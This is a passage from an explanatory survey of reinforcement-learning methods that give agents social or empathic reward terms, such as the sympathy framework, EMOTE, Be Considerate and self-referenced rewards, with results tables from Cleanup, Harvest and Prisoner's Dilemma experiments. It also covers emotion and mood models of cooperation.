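Differences in ability cause similar trouble. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained an agent to cook in a kitchen that someone else would use afterwards. In one test, the meal contained peanuts and the next cook had an allergy. An agent that assumed the next cook would be like itself took one extra step to clean up. The next cook couldn't use the kitchen because it needed disinfecting, which took two steps. In another test, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. This agent made the same kind of assumption as Empathic DQN, though it used a different method.

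Bussmann and colleagues suggest two other rules. Under the silver rule, an agent avoids doing to others what it would not want done to itself, so it would project only its negative rewards. In the pellet example, this would stop the pointless sacrifices but still leave the red pellets unprotected. Under the platinum rule, an agent treats others as they want to be treated, which requires finding out what they want.

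### What behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that might explain an agent's behaviour. In an early experiment, Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, had an agent estimate another's values without seeing its actions or rewards. For a while, the agent took the same action every time it was in a given state and counted how often that state recurred. Because the other agent also influenced which states they reached, the first agent took frequent visits as a sign that the other liked that action. When the first agent added these estimates to its own reward, the other agent earned almost as much on average as when the first was told the other's rewards. The first agent's own reward fell.

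However, behaviour alone doesn't show what an agent's rewards are. The 2024 conference version of *EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B. It may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A. Taking the agent to a third place, C, would help if it dislikes A, but not if it wants to be at B.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't reveal its exact rewards, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. Potential-based shaping, described in the first section, changes an agent's rewards without changing its best choices, and so does doubling all the rewards. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. An inference method therefore has to add an assumption to choose among the possible rewards, and a different assumption can give a different answer.

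### Selfishness that depends on the situation

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined inferred rewards with a social weight that changes from moment to moment. Their learner sees the other agent's states and actions, but not its rewards. It does the following:

1. It trains a network Q̂_j to predict the other agent's actions, on the assumption that the agent usually chooses actions it values highly.
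2. It calculates the reward implied by these values, R̂_j(s, a) = Q̂_j(s, a) − γ·max Q̂_j(s′, a′), and divides it among a short list of events, such as eating a pellet.
3. It rescales the inferred rewards so that their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, add up to the same total as its own.
4. It learns from (1 − w)·r_i + w·r̂_j, where r̂_j is the rescaled reward.

To set *w*, the learner compares both agents' prospects after its action. Let ρ be the other agent's expected return minus its own, divided by the largest such gap, in either direction, among the states it could have moved to. Then

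w = 1 / (1 + e^(cρ))

where *c* controls how strongly the weight reacts. The learner cares less when an action leaves the other agent much better off than itself, and more when it leaves the other much worse off. With c = 0, *w* is always 1/2. With c = 1, it ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 as long as the learner correctly predicts where its possible actions would lead.

The first test of this method was in Pac-Man, with Pac-Man as the learner and the ghost following a fixed policy. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. After eating a power pellet, it could also earn 50 points by harming the ghost. In the smallest maze, with c = 1, the learner's selfishness (1 − w) averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. The formula can't produce 0.86 from accurate predictions, so the learner's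 predictions for some of its possible moves were probably wrong.

Sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than the selfish version and won more often. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its policy was easier to learn, because it could always keep away from the ghost. Some fixed weights also gave many wins and little harm, but a designer would have had to find them by trial and error.

In a second set of games, both agents collected pellets of their own colour, and only the learner could open a door, which lost it 1 point. In one layout the other agent was locked in, and in the other one of its pellets was locked away. The learner inferred that the door was worth 10.8 points to the other agent in the first layout but −2.3 in the second. Opening the door helped the other agent immediately in the first layout, but in the second the agent might be far away when the door opened, so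 the benefit came later. The researchers also counted only the moment of opening as the door event in the first layout, but every step with the door open in the second, which may explain part of the difference. The learner still opened the door in the second layout because it had correctly inferred that the other agent valued its own pellets, though it did so slightly less often.

### Why the scale of rewards matters

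A learner that adds someone else's rewards to its own has to measure both on the same scale. If it estimates the other's rewards at *k* times their true size, it will behave as if its social weight were wk/(1 − w + wk) instead of w. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, an agent with w = 0.3 and accurate estimates prefers to do the opposite of its partner. If it estimates its partner's payoffs at twice their true size, its effective weight is 0.46 and it always cooperates. At half their true size, its effective weight is 0.18 and it always defects.

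Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of an agent's rewards, since doubling them all leaves its best choices unchanged. The sympathy framework's first step also conflates how strongly an agent prefers an action with how consistently it chooses it. An agent that always chooses the same action appears to care a great deal about it, while one that often moves at random appears to care little.

Rescaling all rewards to a fixed total can't correct errors in their relative sizes. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, the learner inferred that an ordinary step was almost as bad for the ghost as being harmed, with rewards of −257 and −290 respectively. It also inferred that the ghost gained only 28 points from killing Pac-Man, although the ghost spent 80 per cent of its moves trying to do so.

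### Translating another agent's goals into one's own

EMOTE uses the learner's own values as a reference without assuming that both agents want the same things. Senadeera (2022), in *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already described empathy as projecting another's state onto oneself and observing one's own response. For example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

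A neural network called the Imagination Network does the translating. It turns the other agent's situation, *s*, into an imagined situation, *s_e*, in which the learner itself would do what the other agent did. The learner then takes its own value for *s_e* as the other agent's value for *s*. Training minimises

(1 − δ)·(error in predicting the other's action) + δ·(difference between *s* and *s_e*)

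where δ is between 0 and 1. The second part discourages unnecessary changes, so that walls stay walls while a red pellet becomes a green one. The learner then calculates the other's rewards from these values with the same formula as before. Because they come from its own value network, they should be on roughly the same scale as its own rewards.

Senadeera and colleagues replaced the network that modelled the other agent in the sympathy framework with EMOTE, and tested it in four games. The two assistive games resembled the door experiments above. In the two adversarial games, the other agent could harm the learner, in which case the learner lost 50 points and the game ended. The learner could step on a button to temporarily reverse their roles and earn 10 points for harming the other agent. One version of EMOTE translated each feature of the scene separately, and another translated the whole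 image. The researchers also wrote a translation by hand, which swapped the pellet colours and replaced the button with plain floor.

| Rate | Selfish | Sympathy framework | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 1: learner won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
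| Assistive 2: learner won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: learner harmed other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 1: learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: learner harmed other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2: learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE improved most clearly on the original framework in Assistive 2 and Adversarial 1, though many of these rates have margins of 0.10 to 0.15 either way. In Adversarial 1, the original framework had failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this failure to the rescaling. Consideration hurt the learner most in Adversarial 2, where the other agent's only aim was to harm it. EMOTE's learners won less than half of these games, while selfish learners won 73 per cent.

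In Assistive 2, the hand-written translation opened the door in only 19 per cent of games, about half as often as EMOTE. The other agent tended to move towards the door, and the button lay in front of it, so EMOTE sometimes translated the button into one of the learner's own pellets. The learner may have pressed the button more often partly because it wrongly inferred that the other agent wanted the button itself.

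A user can at least inspect these imagined scenes and notice such mistakes. Many of the translations made sense. For example, the other agent's pellets took on the colour of the learner's, and the learner's own pellets often turned into floor. In Adversarial 1, the feature version also learned to reverse the button's status, so when the learner had the power to harm, the network translated the other agent's position into one where the learner was in danger.

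EMOTE's advantage over older inference methods was smaller in a game with three agents, where the learner could trample pellets that the two others wanted. Selfish learners consumed on average 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's. EMOTE's feature version reduced this to 1.88 and 1.25, but an older method called relative entropy did about as well, at 1.90 and 1.26, with a similar win rate. EMOTE's inferred rewards were more consistent, but this made little difference to behaviour in this game.

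Senadeera and colleagues describe EMOTE as inferring a unique reward function. It does this by assuming that the other agent's goals are analogous to the learner's and equally intense. Even then, the other agent's action may fit several imagined scenes. For example, the learner would go left for a pellet one or three steps away, but it values these situations differently, and only the penalty on changing the scene helps to choose between them. A learner that had never had anything to run away from would probably interpret another agent's move from A to B as attraction to B, even if the other agent was fleeing A. The researchers acknowledge that the method works poorly if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or entirely different, such as exploring instead of collecting.

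### Keeping options open for strangers

*Be Considerate* takes a different approach, in which the learner needn't identify the others or watch what they do. In its main version, the learner finishes its task before anyone else arrives. It then receives a bonus or penalty for the state in which it leaves the environment:

α₂ · Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Here *s′* is the final state, each V is one possible way of valuing it, and P(V) is the probability that a later user will value it that way. The learner doesn't need to know how many users there will be. α₂ is the weight on those users' prospects when the learner's own reward has a weight of 1, so it corresponds to a social weight of α₂/(1 + α₂).

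Other versions of the bonus make the learner considerate in different ways. It can maximise the worst possible V(s′) instead of the average, or it can be penalised for making things worse than they were at the start but not rewarded for improving them. In one example, six agents want to play with a doll. A learner that maximises the average leaves the doll near the majority, one that maximises the worst case leaves it where the most distant agent can reach it soonest, and one that is penalised for making things worse leaves it where it found it.

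The learner can also protect what others are able to do instead of their expected returns. In another test, it had to return a mail-room key to one of three places, each of which a different share of the possible users could reach. With α₂ = 1, it chose the nearest place, which 40 per cent could reach. With α₂ = 5, it walked further, to a place that 80 per cent could reach, and with α₂ = 25, it walked further still, to one that everyone could reach.

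In a 2021 preprint of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested two agents that acted at the same time. Each had to make a box in a factory with only one key, and there was a one-point penalty for every step. The second agent followed a fixed policy.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Learner's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
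| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish learner left with the key. By returning it, the learner lost 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the other agent's reward was enough to make it do so. With a weight above 1, the learner let the other agent use the key first, which moved 8 points from the learner to the other agent without raising the total. The weight needed for returning the key is far smaller than the social weights of roughly 0.7 that Willis and colleagues estimated for Harvest and Cleanup, because the learner gives up almost nothing by returning it.

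The learner still needs a realistic list of what others might value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain one. If the list is wrong, the learner may do harm while trying to help. The learner may also have an incentive never to finish its task, since finishing can bring a penalty if others' prospects are poor. The researchers proved that this can't happen with the average-based bonus if every step reduces the learner's reward, future rewards aren't discounted, and the learner can finish.

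### Random goals in place of one's own

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, kept the idea of seeing things from the other's position but removed the learner's own goal from it. Their learner makes up many random reward functions and uses its experience to estimate how well it could do on each. It then applies these estimates to the other agent's situation. If Q_k is the estimate for random goal *k*, and there are K of them, the empathy term for an action *a* is

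(1/K) · Σ_k [ Q_k(s_other, a) − Q_k(s_other, do nothing) ]

The learner gains reward if its action improves the other's prospects across these goals. A trapped person can achieve very few of them, so freeing the person scores well whatever they want to do next. Like *Be Considerate*, this reward protects a person's options, but it doesn't require a list of what people might value.

The researchers tested the learner in a grid world inspired by the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who broke a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The learner earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. It could smash vats or walk into one and get stuck, which gave it experience of being trapped. A further term discouraged needless smashing by penalising the learner for damaging its own prospects on the random goals.

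In one layout where the rescue required a detour, learners with only the task reward never saved the trapped person, while those that also had the empathy term and the damage penalty did so in 99.8 per cent of episodes. In another layout, adding both terms raised the rescue rate from 3.5 to 99.7 per cent. With the empathy term alone, learners still smashed empty vats in their way. In the simplest layout without a person, adding the damage penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 0.7 to 99.2 per cent.

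Empathic DQN did well only when the trapped person was close to the learner's shortest route. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak. More specifically, the problem may be that its update rule evaluates the other agent's position only one move ahead, so the learner gets no credit for walking towards a vat it could smash later. Tong and colleagues add their empathy term to the reward, so the learner can plan a rescue several steps ahead.

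Random goals only partly solve the problem of the red and green pellets. The learner would no longer assume that the other agent wants green pellets, but it still wouldn't know that the other agent wants red ones. It would also still assume that the other agent has the same abilities as itself, so it could make the same mistake as the cook who ignored a peanut allergy. And it would "rescue" someone who was hiding in a vat on purpose.

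Mohamed and colleagues went back to having the agent use its own model of reward to judge what happens to others. They applied this approach to groups in which every agent learns, and included a first test of agents with different values.

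## Cooperation among learners that cannot see each other's rewards

In a simulation, the program that computes each agent's reward can share it with all the others, and most social terms, including those of Hughes and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, depend on this. Outside a simulation, these rewards are hard to obtain. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, where agents take a partner's perspective to decide how much of their own reward to give away. Mohamed and colleagues instead keep the ordinary social terms and replace only the numbers that go into them.

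### Judging others by one's own rewards

Each agent learns what its own rewards depend on and then assumes that the same events are worth as much to everyone else:

1. From its own experience, it trains a network to predict its reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It feeds another agent's observation, action and next observation into the same network. The output is the reward it would have received in the other's place.
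3. It adds these estimates up in a running total that fades over time, just as a smoothed reward does.
4. It uses the totals in a social term as if they came from true rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference. Unlike Empathic DQN, it estimates the reward for each step another agent has actually taken. An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples and could forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent keeps training on up to 2,048 stored steps in which it received a reward or a penalty. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the network learns.

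The researchers combined the estimates with three social terms. The first, a benevolent term, adds α times the average of the other agents' totals to the agent's reward. The second is inequity aversion. The third is a form of social value orientation in which an angle sets the weights on the agent's own total and the others' average.

### Crediting a cleaner with apples to come

A running total counts only past rewards. In Cleanup, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead. The look-ahead is meant to correct this. Each agent already has a critic, a network that estimates the future return from a given situation, and it applies this critic to the other agent's next observation:

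x = running total + w_V · γ · (critic's value of the next observation), with w_V = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

The weight w_V puts future and past rewards on the same scale. If γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.95, then w_V is 0.2. An agent that eats one apple every ten steps has a running total of 2 and a future return of 10, and multiplying that return by w_V gives roughly 2 as well.

When the reward included inequity aversion, adding the look-ahead doubled the collective return of five agents in Cleanup. The researchers attribute this to the look-ahead removing most of the apparent gap between eaters and cleaners. However, the agent also adds a look-ahead to its own total, so the gap shrinks only when the critic values the cleaner's position more highly than the eater's. With seven agents, the look-ahead made no clear difference (1,006 points with it and 1,069 without).

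### Changing the reward or the policy update

The agent can use the estimates in its reward or in its policy update. In self-referenced reward, it adds the social term to its material payoff and learns from the sum, as in the earlier methods. Self-referenced advantage changes how strongly each action counts in the policy update and leaves the reward unchanged.

An ordinary update reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better things went afterwards than the critic predicted. In the new method, the agent also uses its own reward model and critic to compute an advantage for every other agent's step. With the benevolent term, it then learns from

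own advantage + α · (average advantage of the others)

If an agent pulls the lever in Escape Room just as two others stand at the door, their gain counts in favour of pulling.

When an inequity-averse agent is ahead of another, it moves a weight of β/(N − 1) from its own advantage to the other's. When it is behind, it puts a weight of −α/(N − 1) on the other's advantage and adds α/(N − 1) to the weight on its own.

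In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, putting the penalty in the advantage is equivalent to putting it in the reward, apart from some rescaling. Let V be the payoff the critic expects. When an agent defects on a cooperator, its advantage is 5 − V and its partner's is 0 − V. Moving a share β of the weight to the partner's advantage gives 5 − 5β − V, where 5 − 5β is the payoff from defecting when the penalty is in the reward.

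The reward and update versions differ once a game lasts several steps, because a penalty in the reward recurs for as long as one agent stays ahead. In Escape Room with five agents, for example, an agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever. Suppose one agent pulls it at the first step while another stays put. With β = 1, the value the researchers selected for the reward version, the agent that stayed loses up to 0.25 points at each of five steps. That can add up to 1.25 points, more than it would have lost by pulling the lever. In the update version, with the selected β of 0.5, staying put moves an eighth of the weight to the puller's advantage at that step. This makes staying look about 0.125 worse, but pulling still looks a full point worse.

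This fits the results. Inequity aversion in the update never got a group out of Escape Room, at any size from two to twelve agents. It did somewhat better than selfish learning in Cleanup and made no difference in Harvest.

### Three games, eight fresh runs

Mohamed and colleagues trained independent PPO learners in groups of five in Escape Room and Cleanup and seven in Harvest. They compared selfish agents, agents that read the others' true rewards, and agents that used estimates of them. For each method, they tried many settings on three random seeds, then trained new agents with the chosen settings on eight other seeds. This guards against picking a lucky run, but the compared methods also differ in their weights and some of their learning settings.

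In Escape Room, inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached the best possible total of 17 in every run, as did agents with true rewards. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7.

The update version works less well in larger groups because it averages over everyone else, so any one agent's action has less effect. With twelve agents, the benevolent learners never reached the optimum, but learners with inequity aversion in their reward still did.

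### Eaters and cleaners

Cleanup shows most clearly who bears the cost of cooperation.

| Agents in Cleanup | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
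| Inequity-averse, estimates in the update | 590 | 40 | 102 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most, but the group split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. The split formed early in training and persisted. Because the benevolent term counts only how much the others receive, a cleaner with no apples of its own can still have a high effective return.

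Agents that learned from a shared or average reward split up in the same way in the Cleanup experiments of Wei and colleagues and of Kim and Sycara. Xu and colleagues compare pursuing the largest total to requiring a healthy person to give a stranger a kidney on the grounds that the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards produced about 12 per cent less than the most productive group but shared the output far more evenly. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The division of cleaning was slightly less even, with the two poorest agents doing 51 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split.

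The look-ahead is a more likely cause of the improvement with five agents than the use of estimates instead of true rewards. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards collected only 964, but only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. The researchers think that true rewards make a cleaner look too far behind, so agents with a strong aversion to being ahead stop eating altogether. This is why tuning settled on a weak aversion for the agents with true rewards. But the estimates in Cleanup were almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards (0.98 to 0.99), so they should have produced much the same misjudgement.

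### Taking turns at the lever

Agents in Escape Room must take turns holding the lever to share the burden fairly, but without a further change the same three agents held it every time. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a running average of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead of the others gets less credit for its next gain.

With the ledger, inequity-averse groups of five shared the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents coordinated poorly and had no way of agreeing whose turn it was. The door needs exactly three pullers for the best result, but each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently without regard to what the others would do. Five agents choosing independently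 at that rate would produce exactly three pullers only 18 per cent of the time, which matches the observed rate. In tests with benevolent agents, a shared ledger of true returns hardly changed the total.

Language models face a related problem when they play without any social term. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose hidden rules they had to discover over five rounds. Agents could see others nearby but never their scores. In teams where every agent ran the same model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the rounds went on, and this was true of nearly every model. The agents' notes suggest that this happened because some saw others cleaning and decided to rely on them.

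The researchers also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. However, Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the Harvest version, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw that others took them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each game had only three hidden configurations.

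### Why Harvest is harder

The estimates did worst in Harvest. Benevolent agents that used them in the policy update collected 416 points, about twice as many as selfish agents, and ate their apples at step 195 on average, about four times as late. But benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 points, and agents with a social value orientation and true rewards collected 744.

One reason may be the reward model. A separate network learned too slowly from Harvest's large images and the few steps with rewards, so the researchers built the model on image features that the policy had learned for choosing actions. Those features may not show where rewards come from. The 50-point fine makes this worse because training minimises the squared error, so missing a fine counts 2,500 times as much as missing an apple.

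The extra output of the agents with true rewards went mostly to one of them. In the benevolent group, a single agent took about 560 of the 657 points, and Nash welfare was 5.6, compared with 35.9 for the group with estimates. The higher figure is still weak evidence of concern for others, because Mohamed and colleagues also trained control agents whose extra term only rescaled their own reward, and these had the highest Nash welfare, at 42.0.

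Inequity aversion with true rewards performed badly, with an average collective return of −1,935, a figure so low that only fines can explain it. The version with estimated rewards stayed positive, at 271, but tuning had given its agents a weaker penalty for earning less than others, and so less reason to fine them.

### Seeing only part of the map

In the experiments so far, agents observed the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then restricted each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares and retuned every method.

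Benevolent agents that used estimates in the update still collected about 1,280 points in Cleanup. With a memory of earlier observations, they collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any group. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, the fairest group under the full view, collected nothing without memory and about 400 points with it.

The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so the researchers tested the look-ahead separately:

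| Inequity-averse agents without memory | With look-ahead | Without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 0 | 111 |
| True rewards | 0 | 573 |

Under the full view, two agents observe the same river and orchard from different positions. With small windows, a cleaner may see only water and waste while an eater sees many apples. The critic can then value the two positions very differently even though both agents depend on the same river, which explains the false gaps mentioned earlier. In the policy update, a mistaken value adds noise to the credit for an action but no lasting penalty.

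During training, the method still gives each agent the others' actions and exact observations, including views of places it can't see itself. Mohamed and colleagues argue that an agent could obtain all of this by watching. That is reasonable when everyone sees the whole map, but someone watching a robot from across a room doesn't see its camera feed. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

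### When apples are worth more to some agents

The method also assumes that every agent gets the same reward for the same events. To test this, the researchers made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and left the settings unchanged.

Suppose an agent of each kind eats 100 apples, so their true returns are 200 and 100. The agent that values apples more estimates both returns at 200, and the other estimates both at 100, so neither sees any inequality. Self-reference therefore pushes inequity-averse agents towards equal numbers of apples, much as the scaled rewards of Demir and colleagues do, and away from equal returns.

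| Poorest agent's return | True rewards | Estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1 | 101 |
| Inequity-averse | 117 | 224 |
| Social value orientation | 16 | 121 |

The poorest agent again did better with estimates. Under every method, though, the two agents with the higher value ate about as many apples as the rest and got about twice the return. Agents that could see the difference in true rewards didn't correct for it either, possibly because tuning had given them only a weak aversion to being ahead. So the experiment can't show whether judging others by its own values misleads an agent that would otherwise have acted on the difference.

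All five agents were still rewarded for apples. With the red and green pellets of the previous section, self-reference would fail as Empathic DQN does. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and revise it based on what the others try to get, which would combine self-reference with inverse reinforcement learning.

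## Joy, anger and fear derived from appraisals

An inequity-averse agent responds the same way to bad luck and bad treatment. Some researchers have tried to make learning agents more discerning by basing the social term in the reward on several judgements about an event instead of a single comparison.

### Judging an event

According to appraisal theory in psychology, an emotion follows from a person's judgements, or appraisals, of an event, such as whether it was expected, whether it helps or harms their goals, and whether they can cope with it. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the example of anger, which arises when a person judges that something harms their goals, holds somebody responsible, and feels at least some power over the situation.

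A learning agent can calculate rough counterparts of these judgements from numbers it already has. If it counts its visits to each state, a low count can stand for novelty. A return above or below its prediction can stand for good or bad news. In a social dilemma, it can also compare its own action with what its neighbours did. Moerland and colleagues give the usual way of turning appraisals into a reward as

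u = r + φ₁·ζ₁ + φ₂·ζ₂ + …

where each ζ is one appraisal and each φ is its weight. Of the 52 papers they surveyed, only a few used appraisals of how agents treat each other.

### Wellbeing and fairness

Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013), in *Emotional Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Social Dilemmas*, started from the familiar problem that ordinary learners end up defecting on each other. They gave each agent two appraisals, individual wellbeing and social fairness. Both are numbers between −1 and 1, according to a review of the work by Collenette. Moerland and colleagues summarise the rules that produce emotions as follows:

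| Emotion | When the agent has it |
|---|---|
| Joy | Its wellbeing is high |
| Sadness | It is egoistic and its wellbeing is low |
| Anger | It cooperates while others defect |
| Fear | It defects while others cooperate |

The emotion then serves as an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. Agents in these designs generally learn to seek positive emotions and avoid negative ones, so anger and fear act as penalties.

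The name "fear" is confusing here. The agent has this emotion when it is exploiting others, perhaps because they might retaliate, and in the terms of earlier sections it would be a form of guilt. It is also nearly the opposite of fear as a property of payoffs, which is the incentive to defect against a defector.

In the 2013 experiments, only some ways of combining the two appraisals led to cooperation. In *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas* (2015), Yu, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that interact only with their neighbours on grids, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-range ones) and scale-free networks (in which a few agents have very many links). The emotional agents cooperated more than ordinary learners such as Q-learning agents. However, the shape of the network and the differences between agents had large effects, and cooperation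 reached high levels only under certain conditions.

### One round on a grid

A small example shows why the combination matters so much. Suppose an agent on a grid plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and must choose the same action against all of them. The following definitions are simplified for illustration:

- Wellbeing, W = (average payoff − 2.5)/2.5, which is −1 for the worst payoff, 0, and 1 for the best, 5.
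- Fairness, F = the share of neighbours that chose the same action as the agent, minus the share that chose the other one.

If three neighbours cooperate and one defects, the agent's two choices compare as follows:

| Agent's choice | Average payoff | W | F | Emotions under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.25 | −0.1 | 0.5 | Some anger, because one neighbour defects |
| Defect | 4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | Joy, but also fear |

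If the intrinsic reward is simply W + F, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 0.1, so the agent learns to cooperate. A designer might instead let fairness decide whether the emotion is pleasant and wellbeing decide how strong it is, with a reward of F·(1 + W)/2. Cooperating is then worth about 0.23 and defecting −0.4. With the roles reversed, the reward is W·(1 + F)/2, cooperating is worth about −0.08 and defecting 0.15, so the agent learns to defect. The better choice for each number of cooperating neighbours is:

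| Cooperating neighbours | W + F | Fairness sets the sign | Wellbeing sets the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| 1 | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 2 | Defect | Equal | Defect |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the last column, cooperation within a group breaks down after one accidental defection, because each neighbour of the defector now does better by defecting too. The same rule makes an agent cooperate when it is surrounded by defectors. Its wellbeing and fairness are both as low as possible, and multiplying them cancels the effect of the low wellbeing. This undesirable result is easy to miss because the formula sounds sensible in words.

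Whether cooperation survives also depends on the network. Under W + F, an agent cooperates if more than two thirds of its neighbours do, so an agent with four neighbours needs three cooperators and a hub with 30 needs 21. On a grid, a square block of cooperators surrounded by defectors shrinks from its corners, where each agent has only two cooperating neighbours. A band of cooperators that spans a wrap-around grid survives, because even the agents on its edge have three. A grid of defectors is also stable, so these appraisals turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt, as inequity aversion does.

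### Anger and gratitude as switches

Emotions can also affect an agent's actions without changing its reward. In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma one counter for anger and another for gratitude. Anger rises when the opponent defects, and the agent defects once its anger reaches a threshold. Gratitude rises when the opponent cooperates, and the agent cooperates once its gratitude reaches a threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the agent plays tit-for-tat, and higher thresholds make it slower to retaliate or forgive.

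They later added admiration and hope. Admiration makes an agent copy the strategy of a higher-scoring opponent. Hope, as Collenette describes it, grows during mutual cooperation. When it reaches its threshold, the agent defects in pursuit of the highest payoff, although most readers would expect hope to make it cooperate.

### Moods that change exploration

Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, added a mood to Sarsa. Sarsa is a learning algorithm that updates its estimate for an action from the reward and the estimated value of the next action it takes. Mood is a number between 0 and 100 that changes after every game. Once the terms that cancel are removed, and apart from a lag of one step in the weight, the update is

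new mood = old mood + payoff − (1 − old mood/100)·|gap between the two agents' average payoffs|

The last part is the Fehr–Schmidt penalty, which weights being ahead and being behind equally. The weight shrinks as the agent's mood improves, so an agent in a very good mood hardly reacts to inequality.

Suppose both agents have a mood of 50 and their average payoffs differ by 2. If one exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiter's mood rises by 4 and the victim's falls by 1. If two agents with equal averages both defect, both moods rise by 1. Moods therefore tend to improve even when cooperation fails, because no payoff in this game is negative. Subtracting 3 from every payoff would leave the incentives unchanged, but mutual defection would then lower both moods by 2.

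Mood affects the agent in two ways:

1. To estimate future reward, the agent averages up to 20 remembered payoffs. The worse its mood, the further back it looks.
2. The agent normally takes the action with the lower estimate 10 per cent of the time, in order to explore. This probability goes up if it is in a good mood (above 70) and was about to defect, or in a bad mood (below 30) and was about to cooperate.

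The researchers simulated 70 agents wandering around an arena and playing a game whenever two met. They varied how much mood raised the probability of exploring. The table gives the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with agents that could or couldn't tell their opponents apart.

| Agents | Anonymous: both cooperate | Anonymous: both defect | Recognised: both cooperate | Recognised: both defect |
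|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sarsa | 2% | 77% | 21% | 50% |
| Memory only | 8% | 49% | 21% | 50% |
| Mood effect of 0.6 | 50% | 9% | 43% | 14% |
| Mood effect of 0.8 | 79% | 1% | 63% | 6% |
| Effect varying with mood | 37% | 15% | 36% | 19% |

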